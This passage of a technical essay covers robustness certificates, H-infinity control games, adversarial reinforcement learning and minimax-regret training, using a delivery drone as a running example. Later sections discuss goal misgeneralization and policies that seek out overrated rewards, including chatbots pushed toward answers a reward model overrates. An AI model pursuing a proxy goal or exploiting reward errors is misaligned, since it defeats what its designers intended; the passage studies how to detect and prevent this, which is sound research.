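holds for every pair of inputs. For a linear system this equals the gain, because the difference between two inputs is itself a possible input. For a nonlinear system it is the stricter measure, since it covers every pair, while the gain only compares each input with zero.

### From a gain to a certificate

A network passes its input through a chain of layers. If the first layer can double the distance between two inputs and the second can triple it, the two together can multiply it by at most 6. In general,

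$$L\le L_1L_2\cdots L_K .$$

For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix, $L_k$ is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches any vector. For a layer of ReLUs, $L_k$ is 1. Szegedy and colleagues treated networks as chains of such layers when they named adversarial examples, and the resulting bounds were very large, according to Brau and colleagues.

A bound on $L$ gives a certificate for any image. The classifier scores every label and picks the highest. Call the gap between the highest score and the runner-up the margin, $m$. If an attacker moves the image by a distance $\delta$, the list of scores moves by at most $L\delta$. The attacker closes the gap fastest by splitting that movement equally, lowering the winner and raising the runner-up by $L\delta/\sqrt2$ each. The gap then shrinks by $\sqrt2\,L\delta$, so the label cannot change as long as

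$$\delta<\frac{m}{\sqrt2\,L}.$$

With a margin of 0.5 and $L=1$, the radius is 0.35. If the network has ten layers, each with a gain of 1.5, the product of the gains is about 57.7, and the same margin certifies a radius of only 0.006. If the change is spread evenly over the 10,000 pixels of the drone's camera, the first radius allows a change of 0.0035 per pixel and the second allows 0.00006.

A large margin doesn't guarantee robustness without a bound on $L$. In an example from Brau and colleagues, an ordinary 56-layer network had a margin of 10.2 on one small photograph, but a perturbation of about 0.07 was enough to reduce it to zero. On the same photograph, a network with $L=1$ had a certified radius of 0.24. Multiplying all the scores by ten raises $m$ and $L$ by the same factor and so, as *LiST* points out, leaves the radius unchanged.

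### Tightening the bound with quadratic constraints

The product rule calculates the bound as if each layer stretched most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose a network has two inputs. Its first layer doubles the first input and halves the second, each result goes through a ReLU, and the last layer halves the first result and doubles the second. Both matrices have a gain of 2, so the product rule gives $L\le4$. But for each input, one layer doubles it and the other halves it, so the true value is 1.

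Computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard, so researchers look for better upper bounds. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, used a technique from control, which is to replace each nonlinear part by an inequality that it always satisfies. If a ReLU's input changes by $a$, its output changes by some $b$ between 0 and $a$, because its slope is never below 0 or above 1. One can write this as

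$$b\,(a-b)\ge0 .$$

The method assumes nothing else about the activation function, so it works equally well for other common ones, such as the sigmoid.

In the example, let the two inputs change by $p$ and $q$, and let the outputs of the two ReLUs change by $b_1$ and $b_2$. The ReLUs receive changes of $2p$ and $q/2$, and the network's outputs change by $b_1/2$ and $2b_2$. To prove that $L\le1$, one has to show that the outputs never move further than the inputs did. Multiplying out confirms that

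$$p^2+q^2-\Big(\tfrac{b_1^2}{4}+4b_2^2\Big)=\big(p-\tfrac{b_1}{2}\big)^2+(q-2b_2)^2+\tfrac12\,b_1(2p-b_1)+8\,b_2\big(\tfrac q2-b_2\big).$$

The two squares can't be negative, and neither can the last two terms, which are the ReLU inequalities multiplied by $\tfrac12$ and 8. The left side is therefore never negative, so $L\le1$.

In a larger network, a computer has to find the weights. It searches for the smallest $L^2$, together with a non-negative weight for each neuron, such that

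$$L^2\|\Delta x\|^2-\|\Delta y\|^2-\sum_i \lambda_i\,b_i(a_i-b_i)$$

is never negative, whatever values the changes take. Here $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ are the changes in the network's input and output. This is a semidefinite program, a type of optimization problem that standard software can solve to its global optimum. The weights do much the same job as the rescaling of signals that tightened the bound for the drone's two rotors.

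The bound can still be loose. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, but the method gives a bound of 2. The inequalities allow both ReLUs to have a slope of 1 at once, although one of them has slope 0 at every nonzero $x$.

Fazlyab and colleagues' program, LipSDP, gave tighter bounds than two earlier methods on networks that classify handwritten digits. For a network with 50,000 neurons, it took about 12 minutes with one weight per neuron, or 4 minutes with one per layer. To handle a network that large, they had to split it into five-layer pieces and multiply the pieces' bounds, which brings back some of the looseness of the product rule.

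A third version, which also linked pairs of neurons, gave the lowest figures but was unsound. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) points out the error, which other researchers had already corrected. The faulty inequality implies that if one neuron's input rises by more than another's, its output can't rise by less. This is false for two ReLUs if one's input rises from −1 to 0 and the other's from 0 to 0.5. The first neuron's input rises by more, but its output stays at 0, while the second neuron's output rises by 0.5.

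Pauli and colleagues made the sound version practical for deeper networks by treating the layers as successive moments in time. Between each pair of adjacent layers, they place a quadratic function that measures the difference between two signals. They require that no layer increases this measure, so the bound carries through the network layer by layer. This replaces a single huge condition with one small condition per layer, and they prove that for fully connected networks the resulting bound equals LipSDP's.

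For an 18-layer network trained on handwritten digits, the product rule bounded the amplification at 26.0 and their method at 13.6. They also searched for pairs of inputs whose outputs moved far apart and found an amplification of 13.3, so their bound was nearly exact. It was much looser for networks with convolutional layers, which compute each pixel's new value from a small patch of neighbours. For one such 18-layer network, the product rule gave a bound of 343 and their method 101, while the search found 15. A laptop ran out of memory analysing a network for small colour photographs. Analysing that network in pieces took seven and a half hours and gave a bound of 1,273, while the search found 31.

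### Networks with a built-in gain of 1

Estimating $L$ more accurately does not reduce it. Fazlyab and colleagues found that adversarial training lowers $L$ as a side effect, but does not guarantee any particular value. Designing every layer with a gain of at most 1 ensures that the whole network has $L\le1$ whatever it learns.

Most such designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The product rule then overestimates amplification only slightly, because no direction is stretched more than any other. These matrices are difficult to train because an ordinary training step leaves them no longer orthogonal. Brau and colleagues describe three remedies. A penalty can keep the matrix approximately orthogonal. A formula can turn freely adjustable numbers into an orthogonal matrix. The training step can also move along the curved surface that orthogonal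 matrices form.

*LipNeXt* follows the surface. It also proves that a single-channel convolution that wraps the image round at the edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. Its network therefore uses no convolutions, and instead shifts some of its channels by one pixel in each direction and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

Training must also produce large margins, or the certificates will be valid but cover only a tiny radius. A suitable loss penalises the network whenever the correct label's margin is below $\sqrt2\,L\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the radius the designer wants.

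With 2 billion parameters, LipNeXt labels 57.0% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and 41.2% are both correctly labeled and certified at a radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. A model trained for a radius of 1 labels 41.0% correctly and certifies 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier network of this type. These radii are still small. A distance of 0.14 spread evenly over the drone's 10,000 pixels changes each pixel by about a third of one brightness step on the scale from 0 to 255. Randomized smoothing has certified some ImageNet photographs at larger radii, but it relies on sampling and its certificates have a small chance of being wrong.

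The software can still be wrong. Brau and colleagues report that researchers who formally verified one such certifier found exploitable flaws in the original implementation. In one demonstration, the implementation certified 98.42% of test digits at a radius of 1.58, although attacks succeeded within that distance. A safe certifier has to estimate how far a matrix stretches vectors with a method that approaches the true value from above. A common method approaches it from below, so stopping early makes $L$ too small and the certified radius too large.

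### Why attention is harder

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, don't fit this scheme because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. An attention layer replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, and it computes the weights from products of the items. The input therefore affects both the items being averaged and their weights.

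Suppose a sequence has three numbers, $t$, $M$ and $-M$, and the weights for the first position are proportional to $e^{t\cdot t}$, $e^{tM}$ and $e^{-tM}$. At $t=0$ the weights are equal and the weighted average is 0. With $M=10$, raising $t$ to 0.1 moves the average to about 5.8, an amplification of 58. With $M=100$, raising $t$ to 0.01 moves it to about 57.5, an amplification of 5,750. Limiting the size of the inputs makes the constant finite, but in this example it grows with the square of the limit.

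Some designs replace the products with distances, but the resulting bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. Others replace nearly every part of the transformer. As of October 2026, Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they considered the modified designs more useful for keeping training stable than for certification.

### Closing the loop

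In a classifier, a signal passes through each layer once, so ten layers with a gain of 1.5 each can amplify a change at most 57.7 times. In a feedback loop with a gain of 1.5 per trip, a signal can grow 57.7-fold in ten trips and about $4\times10^{17}$-fold in a hundred. The small-gain theorem therefore requires the product of gains around a loop to be below 1. A classifier remains stable with any finite product, but a larger product reduces the certified radius and may make the certificate useless.

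If the controller in the loop is a neural network, its Lipschitz constant bounds its gain, so the theorem applies to it directly. This only helps when the rest of the loop is stable by itself, and a drone in the air is not. Suppose its tilt grows by a fifth at every step unless the controller acts:

$$x_{k+1}=1.2\,x_k+u_k .$$

The controller $u=-x$ reduces the tilt to a fifth of its size in one step. The controller $u=0$ lets the tilt keep growing, and $u=x$ more than doubles it at each step. All three satisfy $L\le1$, so an upper limit on the controller's gain doesn't ensure stability, which here requires the controller to push hard enough and in the right direction.

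*Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies* (Donti, Roderick and colleagues, 2020) therefore checks the network's actions instead of limiting its gain. The method starts from a robust linear controller and its Lyapunov function $V(x)$, which is zero at the target state and positive everywhere else. If $V$ always falls at a rate of at least $\alpha V$, the system returns to its target. At each moment, the method computes the set of actions that make $V$ fall this fast even under the worst allowed disturbance. If the network's proposed action is in the set, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the nearest action in the set replaces it. The set is never empty, because it always contains the linear controller's action.

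For a one-dimensional example, let $\dot x=x+u+w$, where the disturbance $w$ is at most half the size of $x$, and let $V=x^2$ and $\alpha=1$. At $x=1$ the worst disturbance is 0.5, which gives $\dot V=2(1.5+u)$. This must be at most $-\alpha V=-1$, so an action is safe if $u\le-2$. If the network outputs −3, the drone uses it unchanged, but if the network outputs −1.5, the drone uses −2 instead. Donti and colleagues build this correction into the network as a final layer, so training accounts for it and the guarantee also holds during training.

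They tested the method in simulation, including on a quadcopter moving in a vertical plane. Under ordinary conditions, the robust linear controller had an average cost of 13.8. Two networks with the safety layer, trained differently, had costs of 11.0 and 8.3, and the best network without the layer had a cost of 2.5. Under disturbances chosen to do the most harm, the cost rose to 545.7 for the network without the layer, 64.8 for the linear controller and about 26 for the networks with the layer. The guarantee covers stability but not cost. On a small electricity grid, the networks with the layer stayed stable under the worst disturbances but had costs of 7.7 and 8.9, compared with 0.99 for the linear controller.

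A designer still has to supply bounds on the disturbance and find a Lyapunov function. For the quadcopter, the bounds covered a linear model's error only near the target state, so Donti and colleagues started every flight close enough to that state that the drone would never leave the region where the bounds held. The robust-control theorem applies in full when the bounds hold, even though nobody has analysed what the network learned.

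### Gain bounds and goals

A gain bound could support a claim about goals only if the distance between situations were small when they call for the same goal-directed behaviour and large when they call for different behaviour. Pixel distance does nearly the opposite for the delivery drone, because a blue landing pad is far from a red one, while the neighbour's red trampoline is close to the red pad. A policy with a small $L$ must therefore treat the trampoline much like the red pad. Brau and colleagues describe certificates for language that measure distance in edits, but a single edit can change which house a parcel should go to.

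The robots kept reaching for the tomato sauce when the instruction changed to name the barbecue sauce. Because their behaviour hardly responded to the change, they would count as more robust if robustness were judged by a limit on gain.

Pursuing one goal can also require abrupt changes in behaviour. Suppose a tree stands between the drone and the customer. The drone should pass on the left if it is slightly left of the trunk, and on the right if it is slightly right. A policy whose steering varies smoothly with position will steer into the tree from some position in between. A robust agent preserves its goal, which often requires changing its output, whereas a robust classifier preserves the output itself.

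Even with an ideal distance, a gain bound would preserve a wrong goal just as a certificate preserves a wrong label. To prove that an agent pursues the intended goal in new situations, somebody would have to confirm that it does so in a set of reference situations, and every new situation would have to lie within the certified radius of one of them. The proof would then be valid, but the number of checks grows exponentially with the number of features. If situations differ in two features, each ranging from 0 to 1, and every check covers an interval of width 0.1 in each, then 100 checks are enough. With ten features, it takes 10 billion.

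## Training against an adversary, from control to the choice of training situations

Nobody can run ten billion checks, but a single check would be enough if it covered the situation the system handles worst. All three fields have tried using an opponent to find that situation and then preparing the system for it. Control engineers let the opponent choose the disturbance. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns its policy by trial and error, made the opponent a second learning agent. In alignment, the opponent chooses the situations in which the agent trains.

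### The H-infinity game

In H-infinity design, the engineer picks a limit $\gamma$ and looks for a controller that keeps the gain from the disturbance $w$ to the output $z$ at or below it. For a system that starts at rest, this means that the output's energy never exceeds $\gamma^2$ times the disturbance's energy. Moving everything to one side gives the score of a game:

$$J=\int_0^\infty \big(|z|^2-\gamma^2w^2\big)\,dt .$$

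The controller acts to keep $J$ small, while an imaginary opponent picks the disturbance to make it large. If the controller can keep $J$ at or below zero against every disturbance, the gain is at most $\gamma$. The factor $\gamma^2$ sets the penalty on the disturbance's energy. Without that penalty, the opponent could always push $J$ above zero with a strong enough disturbance.

Suppose the drone's tilt $x$ grows by itself and also responds to a command $u$ and a gust $w$:

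$$\dot x=0.75x+u+w .$$

Let the output consist of the tilt and the command, so that $|z|^2=x^2+u^2$. Suppose also that when both sides play perfectly from tilt $x$ onwards, the score still to come is $V=px^2$ for some positive number $p$. The score that builds up at each moment must then cancel the change in $V$:

$$\min_u\max_w\Big[x^2+u^2-\gamma^2w^2+2px\,(0.75x+u+w)\Big]=0 .$$

Setting the slopes to zero gives the best command, $u=-px$, and the worst gust, $w=px/\gamma^2$. Substituting both leaves

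$$1+1.5p-p^2+\frac{p^2}{\gamma^2}=0 ,$$

which is a Riccati equation. For a system with many state variables, $p$ becomes a matrix, and standard software solves the corresponding matrix equation.

If the penalty on gusts is infinite, the last term vanishes and $p=2$, which gives the ordinary linear quadratic regulator, $u=-2x$. With $\gamma=4/3$ the solution is $p=4$, so the controller corrects twice as hard. The worst gust is then $w=2.25x$, which pushes the drone further in the direction it is already leaning. The regulator's loop has a gain of 1.79, so by the small-gain theorem it tolerates model errors with a gain below 0.56. The game's controller has a loop gain of 1.27 and tolerates model errors with a gain below 0.79.

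The controller's guarantee holds however the opponent plays. With $u=-4x$, the expression in brackets equals $-\tfrac{16}{9}(w-2.25x)^2$, which is never positive. A drone that starts level has $V=0$, and $V$ can't go below zero, so adding up over time gives $J\le0$ for every pattern of gusts, including gusts that respond to the drone's movements in a complicated nonlinear way.

The equation can also be used to check whether a bound on the gain is achievable. As $\gamma$ falls towards 1, $p$ grows without limit, and at $\gamma=1$ or below there is no positive solution, so no controller can bring this drone's gain down to 1. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control* (2022) explains that when the penalty on disturbances is too low, the opponent may use arbitrarily large ones.

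Adversarial training of image classifiers has the same min-max form. *Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) treats it as a special case of the H-infinity problem in which the layers correspond to time steps and the disturbance acts only once, on the image. The drone's worst gust comes from a formula, but *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) points out that most adversarial machine learning has no such formula and has to rely on search.

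### Learning to play without the formula

For a nonlinear system, the balance condition becomes a partial differential equation that people can seldom solve exactly. Morimoto and Doya's *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (conference paper 2000, journal version 2005) proposed learning the solution instead. An actor learns which command to give, a disturber learns which disturbance does the most harm, and a critic learns to estimate the score still to come.

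Morimoto and Doya first tested this on a pendulum balanced upright, using linearized equations. The critic's estimate converged to the solution of the Riccati equation, and the actor and the disturber came close to the corresponding formulas. To keep learning stable, they started from a controller that could already balance the pendulum.

Morimoto and Doya then used the full nonlinear equations and had the agent swing a hanging pendulum up to the top. On the 1 kg pendulum used in training, an agent trained in the ordinary way needed fewer swings than one trained against a disturber. When they raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction thirtyfold, only the agent trained against the disturber succeeded. This is encouraging, but it covers only one altered pendulum. They had no proof that $J$ stays below zero for the learned controller, so there is no set of pendulums it is guaranteed to handle.

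### When the probabilities are uncertain

Another line of work kept exact solutions by restricting the problem differently. A Markov decision process is a model with a list of states, a list of actions, and a probability for each possible next state. In a *robust* Markov decision process, these probabilities are known only to lie in some set, and the agent maximises its expected return (the total reward it collects, usually with later rewards counting for less) under the worst member of that set. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the idea to 2005 papers by Iyengar and by Nilim and El Ghaoui.

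Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, even for convex sets. It becomes manageable if the set is *rectangular*, which means that the opponent may choose the probabilities at each state without regard to its choices elsewhere. In the simplest version, the opponent also chooses separately for each action, and the value $V$ of a state $s$ satisfies

$$V(s)=\max_a\ \min_{q\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}q(s')\big[r(s,a,s')+\lambda V(s')\big].$$

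Here $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of possible probabilities for the next state after action $a$ in state $s$, $r$ is the reward and $\lambda<1$ is the discount on later rewards. This is a Bellman equation, which gives the value of each state in terms of the values of the states that can follow it. Repeatedly applying the right side to any initial guess for $V$ leads to the solution, because each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\lambda$. But each round can be too slow for practical use, according to *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023).

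Rectangular sets often include impossible combinations. Suppose the drone's route has two legs. An east wind makes the first leg difficult and a west wind makes the second difficult. The drone completes a difficult leg 60% of the time and always completes an easy one. The wind keeps one direction all day, so the drone completes the route 60% of the time in either wind. A rectangular set allows the wind to change direction between legs, so the calculated worst case is $0.6\times0.6=36\%$. A planner that relied on this figure would choose a detour that works half the time in any wind, although the original route is better. The drone's two rotors posed a similar problem, but engineers could keep the structure of the errors and compute bounds on $\mu$. Here, excluding the impossible combinations can mean losing the Bellman equation. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that rectangular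 sets are the only ones for which a Bellman equation works whatever the rewards, the starting state and the discount.

### A second agent as the opponent

By 2017, reinforcement learning with neural networks could control simulated robots with many joints, for which neither a Riccati equation nor a table of states was practical. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) revived the game for these systems. Its premise comes from control, where engineers treat model errors as extra forces. High friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. An agent that learns to withstand harmful forces might therefore cope with a floor or a body that differs from the simulator's.

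Pinto and colleagues trained one neural network to control a simulated robot and a second to disturb it by applying forces at chosen points, such as a walking robot's feet. They rewarded the second network when the first did badly, and trained the two in turn, holding one fixed while the other improved. In a task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, for example, the second network learned to push the upright pole in the direction of travel when the cart was already moving fast. The cart then had to speed up even more to stay beneath the pole. Robots trained this way earned more reward than ordinarily trained ones under most combinations of altered mass and friction. They also did better in four of the five tasks when nothing disturbed them.

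The designer still has to set the opponent's strength, which plays the role of $\gamma$ in the H-infinity game. Pinto and colleagues found that very large forces made learning unstable, and a strong enough opponent can always prevent the robot from succeeding. If the drone's Riccati equation has no solution, the engineer knows that the limit is too ambitious. When a neural network fails to train, the opponent may be too strong, or the training may just have gone badly.

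In 2020, Zhang, Hu and Başar, in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, tried the alternating scheme on linear systems, where they could compute the right answer. In their smallest example, each step multiplies the state by

$$m=2.7+0.45K+0.15L ,$$

where the controller sets $K$ and the opponent sets $L$. The loop is stable when $m$ lies between −1 and 1. Starting from a state of 1, the total score is

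$$\frac{1+K^2-2.07L^2}{1-m^2},$$

and the best play for both sides is $K\approx-5.50$ and $L\approx0.88$.

The loop starts out stable at $K=-4.6$ and $L=0$, where the multiplier $m$ is 0.63. As the opponent raises $L$ towards 2.47, $m$ approaches 1 and the denominator of the opponent's score approaches zero, while the numerator is still about 9.5. The score therefore has no upper limit, so the opponent's training never settles on a best reply, and its updates push the loop towards instability.

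Starting from $K=-6.6$, the opponent has a best reply, $L=-2.56$, but this time the controller caused the trouble. With $L$ held at that value, the opponent's penalty is 13.6 whatever the controller does. As $K$ rises past about −3.5, this penalty exceeds the controller's own penalties, and the total score becomes negative. As $K$ approaches −2.92, where the loop becomes unstable, the score falls without limit. The controller, which is trying to lower the score, can therefore do so by letting the state grow, since the opponent is penalized for every unit of growth. When Zhang and colleagues ran the updates, the controller entered the unstable region even with very small steps.

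Zhang and colleagues proved that a modified scheme avoids both failures. The opponent finds its full best reply after each small update to the controller, and the starting controller must be *robustly* stabilising, meaning that the loop's gain from disturbance to output (its H-infinity norm) is below a limit set by the penalty on disturbances. With that limit scaled to 1, the gain is about 1.33 at $K=-4.6$ and 0.95 at $K=-6.6$, so only the second controller qualifies. From a robustly stabilising start, every later controller is also robustly stabilising, and the controllers converge to the best play. If the designer has only a stabilising controller, they suggest first adjusting it to reduce its H-infinity norm, which worked from $K=-4.6$.

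The repaired scheme therefore relies on the H-infinity calculation that adversarial training was supposed to make unnecessary. The proof covers only linear systems, and Zhang and colleagues leave nonlinear ones to future work. Pinto and colleagues, who used a neural network to control a walking robot, had no comparable test of whether the starting policy was good enough. They also had no proof that the robot would stay upright against a stronger opponent than the one they trained.

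### Letting the opponent choose the situation

In all of these games, the opponent makes the agent's task harder, but the agent's goal is taken as given. A gust can push the delivery drone off course, but it doesn't reveal whether the drone is heading for the customer or for something red. The opponent can test that only if it can move the red object away from the customer.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, by Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, analyses such an opponent. They call a complete description of one situation a *level*. For the drone, a level would be a town, including its pads, trampolines and customers. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal, as in the training town with its red pads. A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy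 goal falls more than a set amount $C$ short of the best return on the intended goal, as in the town with blue pads and a red trampoline.

Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels met in use are distinguishing. Returns run from 0 to 1. Training is never perfect, so assume only that it finds some policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. By Theorem 1, if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy that meets this standard pursues the proxy goal perfectly in use and falls short of the best return there by more than $\beta C$.

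One such policy, used in the proof, follows the proxy goal everywhere. It loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the rest, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. If 0.5% of training flights are in blue-pad towns, a drone that always flies to red objects delivers 99.5% of its parcels, which is within a tolerance of 1%. If 90% of the towns in a new region have blue pads, the same drone delivers 10% of its parcels there.

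Theorem 2 concerns a different objective. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a level $\theta$ is

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is now the expected return on the intended goal. The opponent picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent tries to make this worst regret as low as possible. If a policy's worst regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, then its average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best for *every* mixture of levels, including whatever mixture it meets in use.

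A policy that can see which level it is in can play each one perfectly, so the lowest achievable worst regret is zero. Any policy that meets the standard therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, so its average regret across levels is also at most $\varepsilon$. The red-seeking drone has a regret of 1 in a blue-pad town, however rare such towns are in training, so a tolerance of 1% rules it out.

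Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every mixture must meet the minimax regret standard. The same policies therefore satisfy both conditions, so Theorem 2 comes close to restating what robust pursuit of a goal means. It is useful in practice because an opponent can search for levels with high regret, so the designer does not have to know the proxy goal or which levels would expose it.

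An imperfect opponent weakens the guarantee gradually. If it always finds levels within $\eta$ of the worst regret, the loss in use is at most $\varepsilon+\eta$. The guarantee can fail more seriously when the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose that in some levels the drone faces two identical houses and can't tell which one the parcel is for. It can only guess, so its expected regret in those levels is 0.5, and this is also the lowest achievable worst regret. A drone that leaves half its parcels on trampolines in the other levels then meets the standard just as well as one that leaves none there. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest refining the objective so that it still rewards improvement in those other levels.

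### Worst regret and worst return

The closest relative of H-infinity design would be to maximise the worst return, as robust Markov decision processes do. This objective can still produce the wrong goal. Consider three towns, in one of which the customer's garden has a roof, so that delivery is impossible:

| Policy | Return, red pads | Return, blue pads and red trampoline | Return, roofed garden | Worst return | Worst regret |
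|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flies to customers | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Flies to red objects | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two policies tie on worst return, because the opponent can always choose the roofed garden. Both have zero regret there, since no policy could have done better, so an opponent that maximises regret chooses the trampoline instead. The same problem can arise without an impossible level. Whenever the best possible return in the hardest level is low, maximising the worst return gives the agent no reason to do better than that in any other level.

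In experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, opponents collected the mazes in which an agent's return was lowest, and agents trained on these mazes did even worse than the theory requires. In one maze game, around 80% of the collected mazes were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary mazes. The agents earned little reward in training and learned so little that they also failed on ordinary mazes.

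The H-infinity game avoids this problem by penalizing the opponent for the energy it uses, so the opponent gains nothing by overwhelming the controller with force. Regret has a similar effect because it compares the agent only with what was possible. An engineer can choose the penalty weight $\gamma^2$ directly, but computing regret requires knowing the best achievable return in every level.

### Mice, cheese and keys

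Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three grid worlds where a mouse explores 13-by-13 mazes. They varied the share of distinguishing mazes in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents on distinguishing mazes. Ordinary training drew mazes at random in these proportions.

| Grid world | Intended goal | Proxy goal | Share of distinguishing mazes that ordinary training needed |
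|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Go to the top left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

With smaller shares, the agents still did well on non-distinguishing mazes but reliably reached the corner or the dish on distinguishing ones, which is goal misgeneralization. CoinRun agents did well with 2%, so the threshold depends on the game. It also depends on the agent's input, which in the dish world normally gave the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the input gave each position once, even ordinary training coped fairly well with small shares. Theorem 1 establishes only that a policy with the wrong goal can pass, and which passing policy an agent learns depends on details like these.

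The regret-based methods kept a collection of 4,096 mazes with the highest estimated regret and trained the agent on them repeatedly. The simpler method could only reuse mazes that random sampling had produced. A stronger one also edited them, for example by moving a wall or the mouse's starting position, so it could turn one rare maze into many similar ones. In the corner world, every regret-based method succeeded when 1% of the randomly sampled mazes were distinguishing. The strongest method combined editing with an exact calculation of regret, and it was robust in all three worlds even when only one maze in 100,000 was distinguishing. In the dish world, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

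The exact calculation of regret used a program that computed the best possible return for each maze. No such program exists for most tasks, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues also estimated regret as the highest return the agent had ever achieved in a maze minus its current average. This usually worked, but in the world of keys and chests, the editing method with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. Suppose a maze has three chests and the agent has never opened more than one. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is zero, although it misses two chests. The opponent then drops that maze, even though the agent most needs to train on it.

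### What the opponent cannot supply

Theorem 2 covers every mixture of levels that the opponent can reach. When the training distribution contained no distinguishing mazes and the edits could not create any, the regret-based methods produced the wrong goal, as ordinary training did. Once the edits could move the cheese to a random square, the agent learned the intended goal, even though the original distribution still contained no distinguishing mazes. So somebody has to build a simulator in which the cheese can be moved or landing pads can be blue. This is easier than listing the dangerous situations in advance, but the designer still determines which changes are allowed.

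The reward also has to be correct in the distinguishing levels. Suppose the drone's designers detect deliveries by checking for a parcel on something red. In the training town, this check always agrees with real deliveries. In a blue-pad town, a drone that delivers to the red trampoline has a measured regret of 0, while one that delivers to the customer has a measured regret of 1. An opponent that searches for high regret would find the blue-pad towns and use them to train the drone to stop delivering to customers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state their assumption that the reward is correct in these levels, and acknowledge that it may well be wrong in such unusual cases.

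They also hope that more capable AI systems will make better opponents, so that the method improves as the danger grows. That is plausible for the search, and a capable system might also help build richer simulators. But a stronger search does not correct the reward. If the reward is wrong in some rare level, a stronger opponent is more likely to find that level and train the agent on it.

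## Errors in the reward that the system itself seeks out

A wrong reward does harm even when no opponent exploits it, because an agent that searches for high reward also finds the places where the reward is too high. Suppose the delivery drone can choose among 1,000 equally good routes, and the doorbell-camera reward scores 999 of them correctly but overrates the last by 5 points. The average error is only 0.005 points. A drone that picks routes at random will rarely take the overrated route, but a planner that picks the highest score will take it on every flight, with the full 5-point error each time. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same effect in chatbots. A reward model can be accurate on average over the answers people compared, while training pushes the chatbot toward the answers the reward model overrates most.

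Doyle's LQG controllers were also optimal for a slightly wrong model, but the error in the actuator was the same whichever controller the designer chose. The error in a reward depends on the policy. Control theory can handle some errors that depend on what the system does, since the H-infinity game allows for gusts that respond to the drone's movements. But its theorems need a bound on the error that holds wherever the system goes. If the designers knew that every route's score was within 0.1 of the truth, the route with the highest score would be at most 0.2 worse than the best route. Usually they know only that the score is about right for the behaviour they have already seen.

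### A penalty that works like an opponent

Developers who train chatbots therefore try to keep the new policy close to a familiar one. They subtract a penalty from the reward, proportional to the KL divergence between the policy $\pi$ and a base policy $\pi_0$:

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\frac1\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)} .$$

A small $\beta$ means a heavy penalty. This looks like plain caution, but Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, proved that a policy trained with such a penalty is also optimal for a worst-case reward. Their theorem covers a wide class of penalties. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, worked out which rewards the opponent may choose. For a single decision with a KL penalty, the result is

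$$\max_\pi\Big\{\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\tfrac1\beta\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)\Big\}=\max_\pi\ \min_{D:\ \mathbb E_{\pi_0}[e^{\beta D}]\le1}\ \mathbb E_\pi[r-D].$$

Here $D(a)$ is the amount by which the opponent lowers the reward for action $a$. A negative $D$ raises it.

The proof for a given policy needs only the fact that an average of logarithms never exceeds the logarithm of the average:

$$\beta\,\mathbb E_\pi[D]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\log\frac{\pi_0e^{\beta D}}{\pi}\Big]\le\log\mathbb E_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta D}\big]\le0 .$$

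So the opponent can lower the policy's expected reward by at most $\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_0)/\beta$, which equals the penalty. It reaches this maximum by choosing $D=\frac1\beta\log(\pi/\pi_0)$, which lowers the reward of every action that $\pi$ takes more often than $\pi_0$ does.

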